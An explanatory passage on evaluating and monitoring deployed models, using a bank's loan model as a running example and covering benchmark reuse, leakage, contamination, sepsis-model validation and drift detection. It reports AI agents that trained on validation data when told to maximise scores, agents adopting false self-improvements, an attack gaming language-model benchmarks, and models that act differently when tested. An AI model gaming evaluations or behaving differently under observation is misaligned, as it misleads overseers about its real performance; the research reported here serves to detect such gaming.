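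The Ladder is weaker against people with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data sufficient to keep the leaderboard accurate grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A bank would be in a similar position if five teams shared their results while each claimed a separate allowance of tests.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

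*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for overfitting to test data in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle randomly divides most test sets into a public and a private part. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but see those on the private part only at the end. If they had overfitted to the public part, their public scores should have been clearly higher than their private ones.

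In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference between scores on the two test sets was mostly within two percentage points, and it was about as often in one direction as the other. In the most popular competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions, the difference was at most about one point even among the top tenth of submissions. However, the researchers found more small differences than chance would explain, so there was probably some mild overfitting.

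Five competitions had larger gaps, but their test sets were unusual. In one, the public and private parts weren't random samples of the same data. Another had a public test set of 90 cases. A third had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so these 4,000 carry much less information than 4,000 recordings from different people would. A bank would have a similar problem if many of its test loans went to the same few borrowers. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

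Fregonara and colleagues tested the most obvious form of misuse, choosing a model's settings on the test set and then reporting the score on that same set. They say that well-known implementations do this, often because the official test labels are secret and researchers use the validation data both to choose settings and to report scores. In each run, they divided the data at random and trained 30 versions of a network with different settings. They then picked one version by its validation score and another by its test score, and compared the two on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight kinds of network on each of five tasks, training 36,000 models in total.

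Choosing a version on the test set always gave a higher average score, but not by much. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points, and both methods picked the same version in almost half the runs. On the digit task and a paraphrase-recognition task, the gain was 0.7 to 1.6 points. The ranking of the eight networks was the same on three of the tasks, and on the other two only one neighbouring pair changed places.

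The researchers conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless when everyone does it, and encourage people to report it openly. This is reasonable when the goal is to rank models, but it is worse advice for a bank, which also needs the actual error rate. If the action limit is 5%, a model with a true error rate of 5.5% and a measured rate of 4.5% would not trigger action. The experiment also tried only 30 random settings, without using earlier results to choose later ones. Developers who adjust their model after each result could overfit more.

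Bertran and colleagues think the coin tosses give such a different result because successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, such as a type of network and a few settings. A short description can't contain much information about the peculiarities of a test set. They tested this with AI agents on eight datasets. One agent tried out models and saw their validation scores. Another summarised the first agent's method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third then built a model from only the summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, its model came within 5% of the original's performance or did better.

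They then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents never saw. Some agents had trained on the validation cases. When new agents tried to rebuild these models from short summaries, the advantage disappeared. The rebuilding test identified all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

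A bank could use the same check. If the developers report a surprisingly good score, a second team could rebuild the model from a one-paragraph description without seeing the test loans. If the rebuilt model scores much lower, the bank should find out why. The description may have left out something important, or the original model may have overfitted.

### Tests that report many scores

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from tests with a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*) study tests that report several scores, such as a language model's results in mathematics, coding and translation. Under the Ladder, a submission to a single-score test reveals new information only if it sets a record. When a test reports several scores, a model that is worse overall can still be the best for someone who cares mostly about translation, so many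 more submissions can reveal new information.

They prove that this can greatly increase the amount of test data needed. For any fixed number of criteria, the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria is at least a certain multiple of that logarithm, the amount grows with the square root of the number of submissions. An increase from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but makes the square root about 32 times larger. These are worst cases, in which someone uses the feedback as cleverly as possible.

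Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four public benchmarks for language models. They picked two existing models and created thousands of "routers", each of which sent each question to one of the two at random. They then took a majority vote among the routers that seemed to do well, as in the coin-toss example. In one version, they saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. In the other, they saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all the tasks and better on at least one.

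With the fuller feedback, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones, a false win, in an average of 95% of trials. With overall records only, this happened in 49%. The final router never came first on the held-out questions. On one benchmark, the researchers also required each new result to beat the earlier ones by more than half a point. False wins then fell to 8% of trials with a single score, but still occurred in 67% with several scores.

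The attack used up to 32,768 submissions and was designed only to win, so it doesn't show how often ordinary developers are misled. But it does complicate the advice to judge a model by several measures. A bank learns more about its model from separate results for employees, self-employed people and borrowers with short credit records, but developers could use the same results to fit the model to the test. The bank could show developers detailed results on the validation data and keep a separate test set for the launch decision.

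### Agents that approve their own changes

AI agents make this problem more urgent because they can propose and test changes far faster than people can. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a small language model improve a program that predicts the type of forest growing on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, the model proposed up to eight changes, and the system used the same 2,000 test cases every time to decide whether to adopt one. The researchers measured the real effect of each adopted change on 50,000 other cases.

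| How the system approved changes | Changes adopted per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Real gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the change with the highest test score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Require a standard 5% significance test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Divide the 5% equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

A false improvement is a change that the system adopted even though it had no benefit or made the program worse. Under the simplest rule, nearly one in five adopted changes was a false improvement. For the worst method, the share was 20.7%.

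REUSE, the researchers' own method, compares a proposed change with the current program on the cases where only one of them is right. Suppose the new version is right on 60 of these cases and the current one on 40. If the two were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about 3% of the time, so a standard test would accept the change. REUSE requires stronger evidence because it has to allow for every sequence of earlier decisions that could have led to this comparison. The agent sees only which change REUSE adopted, if any, and not the scores.

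With an overall error limit of 5%, each of the eight proposals in the first round gets an error allowance of 1 in 640. In round 50, after three adopted changes, the allowance is about 1 in 77 trillion. Only a large improvement can pass a test that strict, but large improvements mostly come early, when the allowance is less strict. This probably explains why REUSE did so much better than dividing the 5% equally, which gives every proposal an allowance of only 1 in 32,000.

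The simplest rule ended with the same real gain as REUSE, so its false improvements did little lasting damage. But the experiment was small and used a program that is easy to test. False improvements would matter more if each one carried some other risk, or if someone relied on the list of improvements to decide how much freedom to give the agent. With REUSE, a reviewer would also examine only about three changes per run, instead of 13.

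### Leakage

Everything so far depends on the test data being separate from the training data and containing only information the model would have in use. Leakage occurs when either condition fails, and it can make a model look excellent on held-out data.

Suppose the file for the 10,000 smaller loans includes the number of calls each borrower received from the bank's collections team. The team had called 180 of the 200 people who defaulted and 50 of the 9,800 who repaid. A model that flagged everyone the team had called would have a recall of 90% and a precision of 78%. Using the bank's earlier costs, its mistakes would cost £115,000, compared with £408,000 for the real model. But the team makes these calls after a borrower falls behind. No new applicant has received one, so in use the model would flag nobody and cost the bank £1,000,000.

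A larger test set wouldn't help, because every test case contains the same misleading input. The reviewer has to find out when the bank recorded each input and remove anything it learned after the lending decision. If one input makes a model much better, the reviewer should check that input first.

Leakage can also happen when the bank divides its data. If one of a borrower's loans is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may use what it learned about that borrower to predict the second loan, and the test then won't show how well it predicts for new borrowers. The bank can avoid this by putting all of a borrower's loans in the same set.

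### Test questions in a language model's training data

Language models learn from text that comes largely from the internet, where people also publish test questions and answers. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model has memorised the answers to 200 of them. If it can solve 60% of the other 800, it will score 68%. A better model that solves 65% of all the questions but hasn't seen any of the answers will rank below it.

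The protections against repeated use don't prevent this kind of contamination. The Ladder limits what a developer learns from test scores, but a language model may have learned the answers before the first test. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened in their own experiments. They note that their agents improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, which suggests that the agents hadn't memorised much. But they don't consider the question settled, and say that datasets created after the model's training would be a better test.

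Some benchmarks therefore replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, one of the four that Allouah and Duchi attacked, does this to limit contamination. A buyer can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data cutoff. If the model gets 68% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, contamination is a likely explanation, though the new questions might be harder. A bank can write its own questions and never publish them, but if it sends them to a vendor's model, it should make sure the vendor won't train on them.

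### Testing on later loans

If the bank divides its loans at random, the training and test sets will contain loans from the same months. The model then learns from some loans made just before a rise in interest rates and is tested on others from the same period. But in use, it has to predict what happens to loans made after its training ended.

An out-of-time split copies this situation by training on older loans and testing on newer ones. Suppose the bank wants to know how a model launched in January 2023 would have performed. It should test the model on loans from 2023 and train it on loans made no later than December 2021. The label is "defaulted within 12 months", so in January 2023 the bank didn't yet know the full results for loans made in 2022. Training on those loans would be another form of leakage.

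The model may look less accurate on an out-of-time split than on a random one. For example, the random split might show 102 defaults for every 100 the model predicted, while the out-of-time split shows 140. The second figure is more useful for deciding how much money to set aside for losses. But it reflects only changes that have already happened, so the bank still has to monitor the model after launch.

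Differences between old and new data may be a bigger problem than repeated testing. Fregonara and colleagues describe earlier research in which people built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and by 11% to 14% on the other. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which suggests that small differences in the new images were the main cause. Roelofs and colleagues reach a similar view from the Kaggle competitions, where a test set that wasn't a random sample of the same data caused one of the largest gaps.

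The bank's old loans also leave out everyone it refused, and an out-of-time split doesn't add them. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and measure how many default. If their default risk is 25%, each loan loses £250 on average under the bank's original costs, so 500 loans would lose about £125,000. The bank would then know their default rate to within about six percentage points. It would also have to consider whether it is fair to lend to people who may not be able to repay.

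### Testing at a new site

A model can also fail because it is used in a different place. External validation means testing it on data from an organisation that played no part in developing it. One well-known case is a model that Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018 to warn hospitals about patients likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

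The Epic Sepsis Model was a form of logistic regression, like the bank's three-number model. But Epic kept it proprietary, so outsiders had to judge it mainly by its results. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. With that many randomly chosen cases, Hoeffding's bound would put the measured error rate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate, but the bound would not apply to hospitals with different patients and routines.

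In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in roughly 7,000 stays, of which about 840 (12%) involved sepsis.

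Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, but that its analysis wasn't wrong. The researchers used criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, according to NHLBI, a US government health institute. The outside test therefore changed both the patients and the definition, and the drop from 0.76 or more to 0.63 doesn't show how much each change contributed.

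The model also used antibiotics as an input, which is similar to the bank's collections calls. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the model could seem to predict something the doctor had already noticed.

Later studies confirmed that Michigan wasn't an exception. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies covering 11 sets of results and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of the studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Two more of Epic's models, for readmissions and end-of-life care, also did worse than Epic had reported. But its model for patients whose condition is getting worse had an average AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported, so a vendor's own figures are sometimes accurate.

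Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

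The new version still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model can't give reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. The results also depend on the unit they scored. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 for whole hospital visits, but 0.75 when they scored every 15-minute prediction on whether sepsis began within four hours.

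The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, although both used the same product. A hospital therefore needs to test the model on its own patients before relying on it. By Hoeffding's bound, it needs about 740 sepsis cases to estimate the share caught with an error of at most five percentage points. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months, so it could collect enough in a little over two. A small hospital with 100 cases a year would need more than seven years, and would probably have to pool its data with similar hospitals or accept a much less certain estimate.

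## Monitoring accuracy after deployment

A test before launch covers only conditions that have already occurred. Indirect oversight therefore also depends on conditions staying the same after launch, or on somebody noticing when they change, as they often do. *High Time for Pathology AI*, an article on using AI in hospital laboratories, reports that Vela and colleagues studied 128 combinations of models and datasets and found that performance got worse over time in 91% of them. The article describes decline as a risk, not a certainty.

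### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change, after testing, in the inputs a model receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes three kinds, which differ in how early an organisation can detect them.

| What changes | Loan example | Visible before any loan defaults? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The bank advertises at universities, and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 30%. | Yes |
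| The outcome rate | A recession raises defaults from 2% to 3%, but the riskiest borrowers still default most often. | Partly |
| The relation between them | Mortgage rates rise, and people with high debt and clean records start to default as often as people who missed payments. | No |

A change in inputs may do no harm. If the model is accurate for applicants under 25, it stays accurate when more of them apply. When the outcome rate changes, the model still ranks borrowers well, but its predicted risks are too low or too high. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a lender can then misprice loans while the ranking looks intact. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is usually the most serious, because the model then refuses the wrong people.

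### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring repeats six steps:

1. Log each prediction, with the date, the inputs, the version of the model and the decision.
2. Collect the outcomes, which here means checking the ledger after 12 months for borrowers who defaulted.
3. Compute the performance measure, such as actual defaults divided by predicted defaults.
4. Compare it with the action limit that the bank set in advance.
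5. If the measure is past the limit, investigate the cause.
6. Act on what the investigation finds.

Engineers need to investigate an alert because very different causes can produce the same number. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, describe a shopping website that predicts which customers will leave. One day the logs show far fewer visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily shifted the mix, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed what younger users do, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the format of the data, the feed needs repair. To find out which happened, the engineers have to check marketing plans and error logs as well as the model's inputs.

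The right action also depends on the kind of drift. If borrowers default more often but in the expected order, staff can recalibrate the model. Suppose the odds of default are 1.5 times what the three-number model predicts. Staff add ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to the model's constant and leave the two weights alone. Priya's predicted risk then rises from 15% to about 21%, which is above the 20% threshold, so this small correction changes who gets a loan.

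If the order is wrong, the bank has to retrain the model, restrict it or go back to an earlier version. Retraining too readily is also a mistake, because it replaces a tested model with an untested one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compares a system that can choose among those three responses with a simpler one. In 30 runs on one stream of data, before the researchers had introduced any change, the simpler system retrained 510 times and the three-response system 60 times. Some of that retraining may have been justified, since the data were already drifting a little.

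### How large a change is a signal

Suppose the bank approves 1,000 of its smaller loans in January, each with a predicted risk of 2%. It should expect 20 defaults, but chance alone will move the number up or down. If the defaults are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of these movements, is:

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

Even with a good model, defaults would reach 24 about one month in five, because 24 is less than one standard deviation above 20. They would reach 30 about one month in 50, because 30 is more than two standard deviations above 20. So 30 defaults is a reason to investigate and 24 is not.

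Five months with 24 defaults each would be more surprising than one such month. The bank would have 120 defaults where it expected 100, with a standard deviation of 9.9, which is about as surprising as a single month with 30. Pooling several months lets the bank detect smaller changes, but it has to wait longer. In a recession, both the monthly and the five-month ranges would be wider.

### False alarms from repeated checks

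A limit of 30 gives a false alarm in only 2% of months, but over a year of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22%. If the bank runs the same check in each of 20 regions, it makes 240 checks a year and should expect about five false alarms. Staff who investigate five alarms and find nothing will probably investigate the sixth less carefully.

The bank could raise the limit to 34, which would cut false alarms to about one every two years. But if the underlying default rate in one region rose to 3%, a limit of 34 would have only about a 25% chance of catching the rise in any given month, compared with about 50% for a limit of 30.

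The problem gets worse if someone repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new case. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried this on two datasets, using a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time. Among streams in which nothing had changed, the test raised false alarms on 75% in one dataset and 67% in the other.

Some newer methods limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on, which is the standard that *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) sets. One such method works like a gambler's stake. The bank starts with a score of 1. Each month it works out how probable the result would be if the true default rate were 3%, divides this by how probable it would be at 2%, and multiplies the score by the answer. With d defaults among 1,000 loans, the multiplier is:

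(0.03 / 0.02)^d × (0.97 / 0.98)^(1,000 − d)

A month with 20 defaults multiplies the score by 0.14, one with 27 by 2.6, and one with 30 by 9.2. If the true rate is 2%, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so if the bank raises the alarm only when the score reaches 20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Starting from a score of 1, a month with 30 defaults is not enough to raise the alarm, but if 27 follow in the next month, the score reaches 24.

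The guarantee makes detection slower. After a good year, the score is also so close to zero that it would take many bad months to bring it back up. Practical versions therefore start new scores regularly, which changes the guarantee.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used methods of this kind on 1.3 million American mortgages, with models that predicted which borrowers would pay off their loans early. Many more borrowers do this when interest rates fall, and a lender needs to know whether the kind of borrower has changed as well as the number. Xu therefore used one monitor to check the number of early repayments. A second monitor took that number as given and checked whether the borrowers who repaid early were still the ones with high scores. Staff can recalibrate the model if only the predicted number is wrong, but they should review the model itself if the wrong borrowers have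 high scores.

In data from 2016 to August 2025, the monitor for the number first raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every January and for one left unchanged. The main monitor for the relation between scores and repayment never raised one. A more sensitive monitor, which checked for any change, detected in April 2018 that the relation had weakened for the unchanged model. The results might differ for mortgage defaults.

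Xu also simulated how much the monthly AUC would vary through chance and changes in the mix of loans if the relation between scores and repayment never changed. For the retrained model, this simulated variation accounted for 78% of the variance in AUC from 2004 to 2015, though the estimate is rough (57% to 100%). Monthly dips in AUC would therefore mostly reflect chance and the mix of loans, so a manager has little reason to demand an explanation for each one.

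### A decline that left accuracy unchanged

Monitoring also depends on the choice of measure. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which of its more than five million primary-care patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Its developers trained it on 2016 records, and the agency began using it in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared its scores with what happened to the patients. The figures below are for the top 10% of scores, a cut-off that several of the agency's programmes use.

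| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Recall | 48% | 48% |
| Precision | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Precision fell, and false positives rose by about 18,000. Accuracy and AUC stayed stable, even though the predicted risks had become wrong for the patients at highest risk, so anyone monitoring only those two measures would have missed both problems.

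Precision fell mostly because fewer patients went into hospital or died within the 90 days during the pandemic. The algorithm ranks patients and flags the top tenth, however many patients are in danger, so the flagged group contained more false positives. With recall unchanged, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced precision to about 14.5%. Nineteen inputs also shifted, including the use of telephone and video appointments, but retraining the algorithm without them did not lessen the decline.

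The decline also undermined another statistic the agency tracked, the share of its high-risk patients who had a palliative care visit. This share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, even though the makeup of the group with visits changed, with false positives rising from 61% to 69% of those patients.

Kolla and colleagues did their analysis between 2023 and 2024, so the study shows which measures could have revealed the decline, not whether the agency's staff noticed it at the time. Each outcome was available after 90 days, and a quarterly check of precision would probably have been enough to detect the decline.

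### Outcomes that arrive late

A bank has to wait longer than a hospital. If its label is "defaulted within 12 months", it learns how January's loans turned out the following January. Solozobov calls this wait the blind period. Suppose the default rate rises from 2% to 3% at the start of the year. By the time the first results come in, the bank has made about 12,000 loans, which will produce 120 more defaults than it predicted. At £5,000 each, the extra defaults will cost £600,000.

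The bank can use an earlier label, such as default within six months. But if only a quarter of defaults happen that early, it should expect five early defaults per 1,000 loans, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A 50% increase, to seven or eight, would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the bank would have to pool several months of loans and lose some of the time it had gained. It would also miss a change that affected only later defaults.

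Some software estimates a model's performance from the model's own predicted risks. If the predicted risks of 500 flagged borrowers add up to 140 defaults, the software estimates a precision of 28%. This works while the model is calibrated. If the relation between inputs and defaults changes, the estimate stays at 28% no matter how many of the 500 would default. Solozobov points out that such estimates are therefore least reliable when the organisation most needs them, and usually too optimistic.

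A bank has to wait to learn which loans default next year, but organisations in other fields can pay for some labels early. For example, a hospital can ask a specialist to read a sample of scans again. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) traces this approach through earlier research.

Solozobov introduced drift into a set of about 590,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent, and tested substitute measures while hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of substitutes detected the drift whenever the inputs changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts mental-health outcomes. Checks on the inputs gave no useful warning while precision fell. An alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began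 if outcomes were available immediately, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulated period.

Analysis can't fill this gap because the information doesn't exist yet. The bank can still limit how much it lends before the information arrives. If it used a new model for only a fifth of its applicants in the first year, the £600,000 loss would fall to £120,000, but the bank would also give up most of the new model's benefit for that year.

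### The population stability index

While they wait, many banks check whether their customers still resemble the ones they used to build the model. The most common measure for this is the population stability index, or PSI, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Staff divide borrowers into bands, often by predicted risk, and compare each band's share now with its share at launch:

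PSI = sum over bands of (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now / share at launch)

Suppose 50% of the bank's borrowers were in the low-risk band at launch, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high band, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Then:

PSI = (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. So this index would not trigger an alert. But suppose interest rates have risen sharply and the bank later learns the following about 1,000 loans.

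| Risk band | Share at launch | Share now | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 1% | 6% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| High | 20% | 30% | 4.5% | 6% |

The model predicted about 24 defaults, but there were 60. Its bands no longer distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones. The PSI is still 0.063 because its formula doesn't include outcomes.

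The index can also rise when nothing is wrong. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Every customer then has one more enquiry on file, and a model that counts enquiries will rate them all as riskier. Real lending data also show large shifts. *CredWise* (2026) compares later loans from the American online lender LendingClub with those from 2007 to 2016. The index rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018 for the share of available credit that borrowers were using. The paper cautions that this does not by itself show that a model got worse.

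Another weakness is that the rule of thumb ignores the number of loans. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives the formula for how much the index varies by chance when nothing has changed. With three bands and 100 loans in each of the two samples, the index would reach 0.063 about one time in five. With 1,000 loans in each, it would do so about one time in seven million. A value that could easily arise by chance at a small lender can therefore indicate a real change at a large one.

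Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran daily checks for 30 days on data that did not drift, using ten bands and an alarm level of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases, it raised an alarm on fewer than two days on average, and with 300 or more it raised none. Small samples cause these false alarms because chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18 with ten bands and 50 new cases, according to Karasan and Hekimoğlu's formula.

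Ordinary significance tests have the opposite fault, because they can detect changes too small for any lender to care about. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that if the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, a standard test will correctly reject the idea that nothing has changed.

The PSI is still worth computing because it takes almost no effort and is available the same day. It can show the bank where to look, but the bank needs outcomes to find out whether the model works.

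### Applicants the bank refused

Some people's outcomes are never observed. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes that it biases any evaluation that relies on observed outcomes to assess a decision rule.

Wrong refusals never trigger an action limit based on defaults, because refused applicants have no loan to default on. If a faulty data feed makes the model refuse 300 people a month who have recently moved house and would have repaid, the ratio of actual to predicted defaults stays at 1.

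The group with unknown outcomes can be much larger than the group with known ones. For 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 LendingClub loans with a known result, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 refused applications. If the refused applicants had also received loans, the default rate across both groups would have been 2% if none of them defaulted and 89% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the repayment records alone don't rule out either.

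Lenders often use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, based on the behaviour of those they accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) proposes a careful version in which a separate, simpler model assigns outcomes only to the refused applicants whose outcomes it can predict with fair confidence. The lender then adds more presumed defaulters than presumed repayers to its training data. Using a separate model reduces the risk that the main one will be trained on its own errors.

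Guesses about how rejected applicants would have repaid still rest on an assumption that nobody can check with the same data. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* cites a study by Crook and Banasik finding that the assumption holds only under narrow conditions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) returns to the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. It concludes that these data do not determine what reject inference is supposed to correct. It also mentions research by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with such methods could raise accuracy while recall collapsed. A bank should probably not treat inferred outcomes as evidence that its model works.

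The alternative is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. Lending to 500 of them chosen at random would lose about £125,000, as estimated earlier. Lending to people just above the threshold, with a 22% risk of default, would lose only about £50,000, but it would not test the model on riskier applicants. To monitor the model with either method, the bank would have to keep making these loans.

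Counting refusals takes almost no effort. In the example of people who moved house, the bank would see the refusal rate jump for that group and not for others. This would give a reviewer a reason to look at the data feed, though it would not prove that the refusals were wrong.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a bank's predictions about who will default affect the outcome, because the bank acts on them. This is called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes it as a shift in the data that results from using the model, and notes that predictions can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling.

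Suppose the model gives 1,000 existing borrowers a 10% risk of default. The bank responds by phoning them and offering easier payment plans, and only 60 default instead of 100. The ratio of actual to predicted defaults is 0.6, so the model appears to greatly overestimate the risk, even though its prediction prompted the help that prevented 40 defaults. If staff recalibrate it to predict 6%, and the bank offers payment plans only to borrowers above 8%, these borrowers will no longer get help and defaults will return to 100.

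Charging a borrower a higher interest rate can make default more likely. On a £5,000 loan over three years, a borrower pays about £161 a month at 10% interest and about £199 at 25%. If the bank charges the higher rate to people it considers risky, some will default because of the larger payments. The bank's records will then seem to confirm its prediction, and it will use them to train the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a model's predictions shape the data that developers later use to retrain it.

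Calibration can't reveal whether predictions have created the differences they appear to detect. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions which influence outcomes can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the differences between people. For example, a bank might lend to borrowers who are all alike and whose risk of default depends only on the interest rate they pay. If the bank predicts a 5% risk for everyone and sets its rates to match, 5% might default. If it instead predicts 2% for half of them and 8% for the rest, and sets rates to match, those predictions might also come true. Both sets of predictions would pass a calibration check, but in the second case the bank would have created the difference in risk by charging different rates.

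The bank should at least log what it did after each prediction, including phone calls, payment plans and interest rates, so that reviewers can compare borrowers whom it treated differently. The reliability of this comparison depends on why the bank treated them differently. If staff phoned the borrowers they were most worried about, the calls may even appear to cause defaults.

A randomised trial avoids that difficulty. The bank could randomly choose 400 of the borrowers with a 10% risk, not phone them, and count how many default. But if the calls work as well as in the example, this would lead to about 16 extra defaults, which would cost £80,000 and cause those borrowers considerable trouble. Comparing two kinds of help would be easier to justify, though it would not show the risk without any help.

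### What monitoring lacks in practice

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4). For the report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in spring 2025, the largest with 157 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the comments and excerpts into six kinds of monitoring, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are.

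Participants repeatedly said that they had no trusted standards for monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure, which tools had been properly assessed, or what to do when they found something odd. It is also unclear how often to check, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants also lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, and good data on the right answers.

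The report records what practitioners and researchers find difficult, so it can't show how often monitoring fails. Other reviews describe difficulties too. Okunola observes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that American and European health regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, record-keeping and similar safeguards. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic working conditions.

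Rao and colleagues were mainly concerned with generative systems, which are harder to monitor than a loan model. These systems can give varying answers to the same question, and there is often no correct answer to compare with. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether a letter to a customer was clear and fair. The logs may contain private conversations, which limits who can read them. Some models can also detect that people are testing them, and may behave differently in use.

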